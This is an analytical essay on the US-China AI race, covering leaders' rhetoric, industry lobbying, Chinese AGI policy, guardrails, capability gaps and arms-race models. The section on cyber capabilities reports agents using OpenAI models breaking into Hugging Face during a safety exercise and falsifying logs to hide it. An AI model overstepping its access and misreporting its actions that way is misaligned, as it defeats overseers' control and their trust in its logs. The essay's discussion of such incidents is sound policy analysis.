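On 1 September 2017, President Vladimir Putin opened the Russian school year with a talk to students in Yaroslavl, which the organisers expected more than a million children to watch online. He told them that AI was the future of all humankind, that it brought both opportunities and threats, and that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the ..."

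Putin also said that a monopoly by anyone would be "strongly undesirable." *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) reports his promise that if Russia took the lead, it would share its know-how with everyone, as it shared its nuclear technology. Firstpost's *Country to lead the development of Artificial Intelligence will dominate the world* (2017) includes a less friendly prediction that drones would fight future wars and that the side whose drones were destroyed would have to surrender.

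The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) covers only Putin's opening remarks, which do not mention AI. In them, he urged the children to outdo the country's competitors and added that he did not mean enemies, since a holiday was no time for sad things.

Most people who quoted the speech quoted the sentence about ruling the world. Elon Musk responded on Twitter that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. Axios' *Russia, AI, and the future of war* reported that Putin's more reassuring remarks were "lost in the din". Meyer noted that some outlets even claimed Putin had announced that Russia would use AI to take over the world.

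American policy writers used Putin's sentence in their own arguments. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quoted it in several articles. *Putin and Musk are right* (2017) appeared four days after the speech and said that security leaders in many countries increasingly shared Putin's view. In October, *The United States Can Be a World Leader in AI. Here's How* (2017) cited the sentence as evidence that nations were already competing for advantage. A November article from CNAS (2017) quoted it immediately before discussing Russia's spending on robotic weapons. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations had a different purpose. He wanted the remarks to serve as a "Sputnik moment" that would lead Congress to set a national AI agenda and also promote international regulation.

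The part of Putin's speech that foreigners mostly dropped was a better guide to what he did next than the famous sentence. That sentence is about the stakes. In terms of the earlier games, it raises the value of a lone lead, which gives any government that believes it a reason to race whatever Russia intends. The promise to share is about Russia's intentions, but it was not binding, so a cautious listener had grounds to ignore it. The remark about monopoly is not entirely reassuring either, because a government that dreads somebody else's monopoly has its own reason to catch up. Putin returns to that theme in GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*, where he warns a Moscow conference that the West must not be allowed a monopoly in AI and promises a more ambitious Russian strategy.

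CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credited Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. The quotations of Putin show that his line was memorable, but not that it changed people's minds. *Putin and Musk are right* cited a report on AI and security that its author had already published, so he held his view before Putin spoke. China's national AI plan also alarmed Americans the year Putin spoke.

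There is evidence that a later speech by Putin directly affected a government decision in Russia, though the decision concerned a school lesson and not a weapons programme. Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new 'patriotic' lesson for high schoolers* (2024) reports that the Education Ministry rewrote a lesson at the last minute to include Putin's latest remarks on AI, among them that nobody can ban it. The ministry had never updated its course materials in the middle of a term because of a presidential speech.

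### What American officials have asked for

There is better evidence that the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, influenced American policy. In 2021 it warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The following year the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chips and the equipment to make them. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, links the controls to officials including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission before he joined the White House science office. Matheny's move and the resemblance between the controls and the commission's recommendations suggest that it had some influence, but they don't prove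 that it caused the controls, since the same officials might have wanted them anyway.

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went further and called on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *On War*, a student paper on superintelligence and great-power rivalry (Ye, 2024). Americans built the atomic bomb in secret and at enormous cost because they feared that Nazi Germany would get one first, so calling for another Manhattan Project implies that the country faces a similar danger and should accept a similar effort.

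In the theory's terms, the commission had official standing and an audience in Congress, claimed an emergency, and proposed an exceptional measure. But it had no power to spend money or bind anybody, so its recommendation is good evidence that an official body had come to think in these terms, and much weaker evidence that the government had. The recommendation also gave Beijing a sentence to quote, much as Putin had given Washington one. Ye raises the possibility that American rhetoric and trade restrictions are "the cause, not the response" of the race.

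Donald Trump repeatedly used the China argument in the autumn of 2026, but he drew different conclusions from it. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. The next day Trump said he did not want to give up the American lead over China, ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he accepted that the government could set some guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He wanted to stay ahead because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month, after Xi's visit, he promised not to put on the brakes.

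Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports two more sets of remarks by Trump. In September he telephoned Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax. He said AI's critics were playing into the hands of people, possibly including China, who did not want it to succeed. In November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, he told *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, but he still opposed rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position". He also said that China had no guardrails, although Chinese law requires security assessments for public generative AI services.

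Later that month, in Shenzhen, he rejected "globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). The next day, at a news conference in Washington, he announced the "joint guardrails" with Xi and threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad. His reason, quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026), was that "China will take all of them".

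Trump's speeches only partly fit the theory. He presents a Chinese lead as a disaster for the country, but he calls the technology itself "almost completely good". He also talks about winning and losing, which is not quite a claim about survival, and a president could say much the same about a trade war. Vice President Vance's warning about Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI is a clearer claim about survival.

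Leaders have used similar warnings about Chinese AI to justify different policies, so an audience can accept the threat and still disagree about how to respond. Biden's officials used the danger of a Chinese lead to justify export controls. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Trump's adviser David Sacks said it showed that Trump was right to cancel Biden's safety order. Sacks also thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones, which is an argument for selling China some. By November 2026 the same danger was a reason to punish companies for investing overseas. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) points out that race talk ties AI to national security and so encourages the government to review and license American AI, which is roughly the opposite of what its supporters in the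 industry want.

The China argument also fails sometimes. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the country would lose the race to China without the ban, but it did not become law, even though Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and the White House.

### What Chinese leaders say

Chinese leaders call AI strategic too. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China should occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. At another session in April 2025 he urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of unprecedented risks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* sees a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice in such language. Its main example is Beijing's July 2023 rules for generative AI, which dropped the draft's blanket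 licensing requirement. But the final rules kept algorithm filings, security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values", so Beijing did not sacrifice much. The article also acknowledges that China's internal policy debates are opaque. Outsiders rarely learn whether officials connected a speech to a change in the rules.

China's diplomats speak differently to foreigners. Three Foreign Ministry spokespeople objected to confrontational talk about AI within about three months in 2026. In June, Mao Ning said that "contest and rivalry" should not dominate AI, according to Global Times' *'AI should not be owned by major countries'* (2026). In August, a reporter asked Lin Jian about an American plan to tell members of a US-led AI partnership that they could not also join rival initiatives. According to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026), Lin replied that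 countries could choose their own partners and should abandon the "zero-sum mentality".

The September objection concerned an American company. Amodei had argued for a slowdown but also said that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger US national security. Guo Jiakun answers in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) that fear-mongering and vicious competition serve nobody. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* renders "fear-mongering" as "threat narratives", which is close to the scholars' idea of securitisation.

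The ministry denies that there is a threat to try to make the American warning fail at the second step. Its audience includes governments that Washington wants to keep out of Chinese initiatives. Xi made a similar appeal in July, when he told a Shanghai conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also offered to help developing countries build up their own AI.

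Officials can make these statements without committing to anything, so they are weak evidence of restraint. Chinese officials also warn of threats. In 2023 Ambassador Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was seeking technological hegemony and maliciously obstructing others. American leaders usually warn about China getting ahead, while Chinese diplomats warn about America shutting others out.

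### How companies use the race

Some of the most vocal leaders work for AI companies. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's investigation, which draws on a forthcoming paper by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, argues that firms have used the same message to win contracts and fend off regulation.

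Even before ChatGPT, technology leaders cited Chinese competition when warning against regulation. In 2018, at a Senate hearing on the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg said that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Notes prepared for the hearing, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

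In 2024 California legislators proposed a bill, SB 1047, to make companies test powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though the veto doesn't show that the warning persuaded him. The firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI later launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour the industry's agenda and opposes policies that it says would help China.

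Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, and Scale AI both pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to meet the Chinese threat. Scale AI's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funds rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both firms won large contracts. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying, but the Pentagon may have reached the same view of China on its own.

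OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and cite the rivalry in support of every proposal. The company wanted faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. The first two are obviously relevant to a contest with China, while the third would also save OpenAI a good deal of money.

Companies tend to define winning the AI race in ways that match what they sell. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls export controls "misguided" and thinks America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers for customers, wants tighter controls. Both companies could be sincere, but they cannot both be right about what the race requires. A government that takes its strategy from industry therefore has to choose which industry to follow.

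Leaders' warnings about rivals have sometimes failed to persuade officials. According to Transformer, *The New Yorker* reported that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, the commission that advises Congress recommended an American project of the same name.

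The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* goes further than Transformer and says that those who have used the arms-race idea since the mid-2010s have mostly been people with industry motives pushing back against regulation. Transformer grants that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". It also discloses that its own main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, once gave OpenAI $30 million and funded two of the research institutes that the article credits with shaping Biden's China policy.

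Executives can reply that the competition is real and that they know it better than their critics do. Their engineers test Chinese models, and their sales staff lose customers to them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites 2025 figures in which the gap between the best American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Anthropic says that it caught Chinese laboratories copying its models. Executives have an interest in talking about this threat, but they may also be better informed about it. And Werner, who is critical of the companies, finds in Amodei's and Altman's early writing a deep conviction that the winner of the AI race would take everything, so they did not invent the idea for a lobbying campaign.

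This is a good reply when the beliefs are about progress, because a company that competes with Chinese developers has real evidence of what they can do. But the company has no special knowledge of what Xi wants or how much he would give up to get it, and OpenAI's claim that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" is partly about those priorities.

One way to judge a speaker's sincerity is to check whether the argument ever goes against the speaker's own interests. Amodei's call for a slowdown is some evidence of his sincerity, because someone making only a sales pitch would have left it out. But he asked the whole industry to slow down, which would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone. Seeking China's cooperation on safety while denying it chips seems more coherent than the Internet Governance Project allows. During the Cold War, the United States negotiated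 arms limits with the Soviet Union while restricting the technology it could buy.

### Can anyone measure the effect?

The first attempts to measure talk of an AI race counted words. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from a seven-year period for *Mainframes* (2020). The number of articles that presented AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell. A sequel, *Contending Frames* (2021), compared competition with three other ways of presenting AI: killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. The studies show that how often one comes across a story can be a poor guide to its importance. They predate ChatGPT and the chip controls, however, and the debate has changed since.

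*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and groups the speakers' common assumptions into themes. One theme is "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies promote the country's culture, values and interests. At the hearings, Rijul Gupta, who ran a company called DeepMedia AI, warned senators against adopting the regulations "that China has put in place". His concern was that rules would make America resemble China, not that they would slow the country down and make it lose to China. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that China has no guardrails, though both are arguments against regulation. A study of this kind can identify the arguments people make, but not which ones changed a senator's vote.

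Experiments come closer to showing cause and effect. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, published in 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned people to read a nationalist argument about AI competition with China, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or no message. They then asked about investing more in military AI and about cooperating with China. People generally did not treat the two as opposites, so a politician who wins support by promising to beat China may not turn the public against cooperating with it. But the survey is eight years old, and reading a paragraph once is different from hearing the same message for years.

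Whether Washington treats AI as a security priority depends largely on a few hundred legislators and officials rather than the public. Researchers can't easily assign these people to experimental groups, so the available evidence is testimony. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it is an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done. The failed ban on state AI laws is a major counterexample.

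Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026), in *How national narratives drive AI policy*, compare the United States, China and the European Union in pairs. They conclude that different national stories about AI lead to clashing policies and so to weak international rules. The comparison fits the theory, but it can't easily separate the effect of a story from the effect of the interests behind it, because the three also differ in many other ways, including how many leading AI companies each has to protect.

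### Do rivals believe any of it?

Leaders talk mainly to people at home, and foreign governments know this. Trump became friendlier to guardrails just after the Democrats won an election, and defence companies talk about China when Congress is writing budgets. A competent Chinese analyst would not take every such remark literally. If rivals discount these statements, talk of a race can't do much to cause one.

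American officials gave the same warnings about China in private as in public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters on their background conversations with Biden's senior staff, who made clear that every move was meant to keep China from getting there first on AI, whatever the administration said in public about ethics and jobs. These remarks were not intended for voters, although officials who brief reporters expect the gist to be published, so a Chinese analyst who had dismissed the public warnings as electioneering would have been wrong.

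There is also some evidence that people in China listen to these statements. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark at one meeting, but it shows how a rival could respond to a speech without believing all of it. Hawks in the other capital will use the speech to support their case even if they know the speaker had an election to win.

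Aggressive rhetoric can also constrain leaders, Ye notes, by making it politically harder at home to back away from the competition. A president who has told voters that second place means defeat will find it harder to defend an agreement that lets China catch up. Yet Trump announced joint guardrails with Xi a day after denouncing "globalist regulation", so this constraint may be fairly weak, at least for a leader who isn't seen as soft.

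Whatever American leaders say, Beijing can see what Washington does, and losing access to chips is reason enough for concern. Werner describes how China limited exports of the metals gallium and germanium after the American chip controls of 2022, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. But the fund was the third round of such investment in a decade, so China began building up its chip industry well before the controls.

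Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race could draw China in. They cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that people linked to the United States constructed and promoted the story of a race to superintelligence almost entirely by themselves. If so, the story should affect America first. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh listed developers cutting corners on safety as one danger, and a company that believes in the race may do so even if nobody in Beijing has heard the story.

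## What do Washington and Beijing believe about each other, and are they right?

Most American talk of an AI race assumes that China is racing too. In the strongest version, Beijing is rushing to build AGI, or AI that would give its armed forces a decisive advantage. The Chinese counterpart is that Washington wants to dominate AI and hold China down. Both are mainly beliefs about priorities. A government can want these things without sacrificing much for them, so the evidence that matters most is what each government has been willing to give up for AI.

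### Is China racing for AGI?

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, who disagree about whether Chinese officials are committed to AGI, whether the laboratories think it is close and whether investors are putting a lot of money into it. The best evidence about the officials' commitment is "AI Plus", a programme that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in August 2025.

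The targets in *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) are for how widely AI is used. New smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) are to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The programme covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, including details such as farm drones, elder care and official paperwork.

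According to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese professor Gong Ke said the policy document does not mention AGI or chips because the government cares more about spreading AI through the economy. He was right about AGI, but in the document the State Council does promise to support chips and very large computing clusters. Matt Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, also finds little in it about the most advanced models.

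The five-year plan that China's legislature adopted in March 2026 gives AI much more prominence than the last one did. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. The new plan's only reference to AGI is a promise to explore paths towards it. Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. She takes the word "explore" as a sign that Beijing isn't convinced that current methods are the only route, or doesn't want to tie its strategy to a disputed idea.

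Even that phrase may not mean what Americans mean by AGI. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, translates the Chinese term as "general-purpose" AI, which describes a tool with many uses and not necessarily a machine with a human-like mind. She also notes that the government's 2026 work report leaves AGI out. Beijing seems to regard AGI as something for researchers to explore over several years while everyone else uses existing AI.

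In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Matthew Johnson (2025) argues the opposite in detail. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with core human mental abilities. In 2023 the city promised to fund large models and explore "new paths toward AGI", including robots and brain-like designs. Shanghai picked out five branches of AGI research in April 2025, the same month Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Johnson thinks Beijing treats applications and AGI as parts of one effort, so it is a mistake to ask which it prefers. Useful products bring in money and political support, and frontier research makes China less dependent on foreign technology.

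Schaefer is persuasive on that point, since the same chips, data and engineers can serve both aims. He is less persuasive when he treats AI Plus as a set of AGI targets, because its numbers measure how widely people use AI products. The translation also makes some of his evidence look stronger than it is. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held what he calls general AI competitions in 2023, but both were contests for applications, and Costigan's translation makes them sound more like trade fairs for useful software. The Chinese term also appears in the 2017 national AI plan, in a passage that Johnson quotes, so Schaefer is not quite right to describe its 2026 appearance as the first.

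Some Chinese executives want AGI in the American sense. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said he hopes to create it. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Johnson sees this as a sign of what the Party thinks, but Alibaba sells computing power and would benefit if customers believed Wu. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats both men as exceptions among Chinese developers, who mostly compete to make AI efficient, get people to adopt it and build it into cars, phones and robots.

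Beijing's chip policy suggests that it does not expect AGI soon. After Washington relaxed its controls to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, Beijing restricted the imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. A government that thought AGI would settle the contest within two or three years would probably have bought every chip it could. Restricting imports makes more sense for a government that expects the contest to last for decades and fears that Washington will cut off the supply again. The restrictions are therefore good evidence that Beijing is not sprinting toward AGI, but they are not evidence against a longer race.

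Government subsidies also seem to have more to do with self-reliance than with AGI. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management, writing for DigiChina, describes a Finance Ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20 percent price advantage when the government compares bids, and energy subsidies that have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres using Chinese AI chips. A company can benefit from both without working on AGI.

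The Wire China concludes that China doesn't appear to be racing towards AGI, and Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view about superintelligence. They point out that nobody has yet imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Chinese companies give away most of their leading models, which would be strange if China saw them as decisive weapons. Sun offers a commercial explanation, that a company short of chips may do well to give away its model and compete on efficiency. Chorzempa adds that the five-year plan would not stop companies from keeping later models to themselves.

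### Does China want a military advantage?

China certainly wants to use AI in its military. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the country's five-year plan prioritises the armed forces' transition to "intelligentised" warfare, a Chinese term for fighting that relies heavily on AI, and emphasises unmanned and autonomous systems. The State Council's AI Plus document also calls for using AI in "maintaining and shaping national security".

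It is less clear that Beijing expects the advantage to be decisive. A drone swarm needs good sensors and cheap motors more than it needs AGI, so a large military AI programme is not evidence of an AGI programme. Published plans also describe what an army hopes to become, and most large armies hope to use more AI. Pentagon planners have good reason to assume that Chinese forces will use AI wherever it helps them, but too little evidence to assume that those forces are counting on AI to win a war outright.

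### Does Washington want dominance and containment?

Chinese officials who accuse the United States of wanting to dominate AI can quote Americans to support the charge. The White House wants "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", according to its AI Action Plan, which Chorzempa cites. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He doesn't speak for the government, but a Chinese reader could understandably take note of the reference to slowing rivals.

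Dominance and containment are different aims. A company can dominate a market by selling to everyone in it. The Wire China describes the Trump administration as fairly sceptical about AGI and more concerned with keeping American AI technology ahead around the world. Containment means denying technology to China, as the chip controls do. But the same administration let Nvidia sell H200 chips there, which Rendall and colleagues take as evidence that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

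What Chinese officials tell one another may be a better guide to their beliefs than what diplomats tell the UN. Schaefer quotes an article in *Study Times*, the journal of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. The article cites American and European subsidy laws as "unconventional means" to "compete for future industrial dominance" to explain why China should take "extraordinary measures" of its own. Because it includes Europe, the article seems to be claiming that every major economy uses such means, more than making an accusation of containment.

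In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), written for the state-run *Beijing Review*, Edemilson Paraná calls the rivalry real but sees something like a "technological security dilemma". He argues that American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs more restrictions. The article appeared three days after Xi left Washington, when a conciliatory tone suited both governments, so it may reflect that week's diplomacy more than settled opinion in Beijing.

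Chorzempa finds the two countries' plans strikingly similar. Chinese planners want to "storm heavily fortified positions" and win the initiative in "fierce international competition", and both governments want to speed up almost everything. If such language proved hostile intentions, both governments would have them.

### Does China have guardrails?

Trump's claim in November 2026 that China has no guardrails is wrong. The main binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public:

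- Since March 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion.
- Since January 2023, providers of tools that generate or alter images, voices and video have had to label realistic fakes and check their users' identities.
- Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI have had to keep illegal content out of its answers. If the service could influence public opinion, they must also carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm.
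- Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry a visible label and a hidden marker in the file.

By early 2026, China's internet regulator had registered more than 1,177 generative AI services, nearly a quarter of them from organisations with links to the state, according to Harvard D3, a research institute.

The gaps in China's AI rules mostly concern frontier models. The 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a powerful system and use it internally without registering it. The security assessments deal mainly with political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial law, and much less with whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developers' control. Separate rules require ethics committees for some sensitive research, but institutions usually appoint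 their own. None of these rules limits how powerful a model can be or governs what the armed forces build. In 2025 the State Council was still calling for more work on AI legislation.

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains part of the approach in the DigiChina collection. Under what the five-year plan calls "trigger-based regulation", officials let a technology develop and step in quickly when it causes visible harm. This may work well for fraud or fake videos, but it is less reassuring for an irreversible accident. Trump would have been closer to the truth saying that Chinese law leaves frontier research largely alone, though American federal law does too.

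### How far behind is China?

By one popular measure, China is barely behind the United States. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded the lead several times. News reports quote a comparison from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored more than 1,300 and the best Chinese model scored below 1,000 (Fortune, 2026). In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's best model scored 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026).

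The Next Web gives the remaining gap as 2.7 percent, which is 39 points as a share of 1,464. That percentage means very little because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent without any change in the models. The gap in points is more informative, since a model with a 39-point lead should win about 56 percent of votes and one with a 300-point lead about 85 percent. American models have therefore gone from winning easily to winning slightly more often than not.

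Votes are an imprecise way to compare very good models. Most people ask everyday questions, and if both answers are right, they choose the one they like better. A model that could work alone on a program for a whole day would win few extra votes for it. Companies in both countries have also released new models since March.

The gap can also be measured in months, although the answer depends on which models one compares. Brookings reports that V3.2, a free model from DeepSeek, nearly matches OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning tasks. DeepSeek released it in December 2025, four months after GPT-5 and about two weeks after Gemini 3. Trump's estimate of a year or more is much longer. He may have been thinking of unreleased models or chips, or he may not have had a precise measure in mind.

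A country can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. Suppose the longest job the best models can finish doubles in length every six months, and one country is always six months behind. When the leader's models can finish a two-hour job, the follower's can finish a one-hour job. About two years later, the leader's can finish a forty-hour job and the follower's a twenty-hour job.

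Some of Chinese developers' progress may come from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a rival's model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported distillation. Brookings thinks it explains only part of the Chinese success, because Chinese laboratories publish technical advances that American AI leaders recognise as genuine. Distillation is also more useful for keeping up than for overtaking, since it requires a stronger model to learn from.

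The United States has a clear advantage in chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings, which expects Chinese developers to have less computing power for the foreseeable future. Sun reports that Alibaba has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips. But Schaefer, who also wrote for the DigiChina collection, notes that many Chinese organisations run their own small data centres, which compete for scarce chips and use them less efficiently than the big cloud companies would.

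Counting chips can overstate the American lead, because Chinese engineers have become good at managing with fewer. One of their methods, quantisation, stores the numbers inside a model less precisely. A number stored in eight bits takes half as much memory as one stored in sixteen, so the same chip can hold a model about twice as large. Another method, mixture of experts, divides a model into specialised parts and runs only a few of them for each piece of text.

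China is ahead on some measures of adoption. Brookings reports that developers have downloaded Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. The Next Web reports that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, doubts that such figures are the right test. It notes that many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit, and suggests looking at output per worker instead of the number of robots.

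Cyberattack capabilities are harder to compare because much of the public evidence comes from incidents. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents using OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Treasury Secretary Bessent says attackers are using Chinese models. If he is right, models from both countries can do serious damage, but finding out which are better would require testing them on the same task under the same conditions.

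With so many measures available, people can choose the one that suits them. An American official who wants tighter chip controls can cite Arena as evidence that China has caught up, while one who defends the existing controls can cite computing power as evidence that they work. A Chinese company can mention its Arena score to investors and its chip shortage to officials who hand out subsidies.

Chinese planners seem more confident than they used to be. Many researchers noticed this in the five-year plan, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). One of them, Meicen Sun, recalls that five years earlier Chinese science officials still saw themselves as catching up and didn't want to be too far behind the United States.

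### Why outsiders misjudge AI

Analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. They consider assessments of what AI can do imprecise, unscientific and often wrong. Two governments can look at the same models and disagree about which country is ahead. Rendall and colleagues worry that in a crisis each government might expect to win, perhaps without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks.

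A country can also exaggerate its progress on purpose. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that AI advances are fairly easy to fake and that rivals may then spend heavily on copying an ability nobody has. A company could film a robot fifty times and show only the attempt that worked, or have someone control it remotely.

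Outsiders can just as easily underestimate a rival. Companies hold much of the evidence and may use a model internally for months before they release it, so a foreign government that judges them by their products will be out of date. The companies' own governments may not know much more. Triolo says Washington and Beijing must make companies report serious AI incidents before the two governments can warn each other, which suggests that neither can be sure of hearing about such incidents now.

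The overlap between civilian and military uses adds to the confusion. The AI Plus document covers both crop-spraying drones and national security, and an analyst who learns that a Chinese ministry has ordered better drone navigation software can't tell whether it is for farming or national security.

When evidence about a rival's progress is this poor, analysts tend to fill the gaps with what they already believe about its priorities. Those who think Beijing is bent on domination will suspect that it has better models than it shows, while others will accept the published scores. They can disagree for years because the evidence is too weak to prove either side wrong.

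### Which beliefs hold up?

Public evidence supports the American belief that China wants to lead in AI and use it for military advantage. It also shows that China is close behind in models that anyone can use. But it doesn't support the claims that Beijing has staked its policy on reaching AGI first or that China has no rules for AI. The evidence also supports the Chinese belief that Washington wants to dominate AI and slow China's access to computing power. The idea that Washington wants to stop Chinese AI altogether is an exaggeration, though, since Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell China advanced chips.

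A secret Chinese AGI programme is harder to rule out. Julian Gewirtz, a China specialist who served in the Biden administration, has asked whether the public emphasis on applications might be a smoke screen. Sheehan concedes that it might, but replies that money, chips, talent and official attention are scarce in China, and that the Party is directing its largest effort towards applications. This is a good reply if AGI requires enormous computing power, but it would be weaker if one of the other routes to AGI that the city of Beijing has been funding needed much less.

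Public documents also can't show what either government would do if it came to believe AGI was close. Chinese planners increased their mentions of AI from six to 52 in five years, and they could change their minds about AGI faster than that. American officials therefore have reason to worry about China's future priorities even if everything Beijing now publishes is sincere. Chinese officials have a similar problem, because Washington could withdraw its permission for Nvidia's sales at any time.

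## Do these beliefs drive the race, or do profit and domestic politics?

A government can sincerely fear a rival and still build AI mainly for other reasons. How much the fear matters depends on how much less the government would do without it. The evidence comes from past military budgets, the timing and scale of decisions about AI, and a few occasions when somebody slowed down.

### Richardson's equation

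Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he was serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. According to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, his model of an arms race has prompted far more statistical work than game theory has. It has one equation for each of two states:

change in own effort = (reaction × rival's effort) − (fatigue × own effort) + grievance

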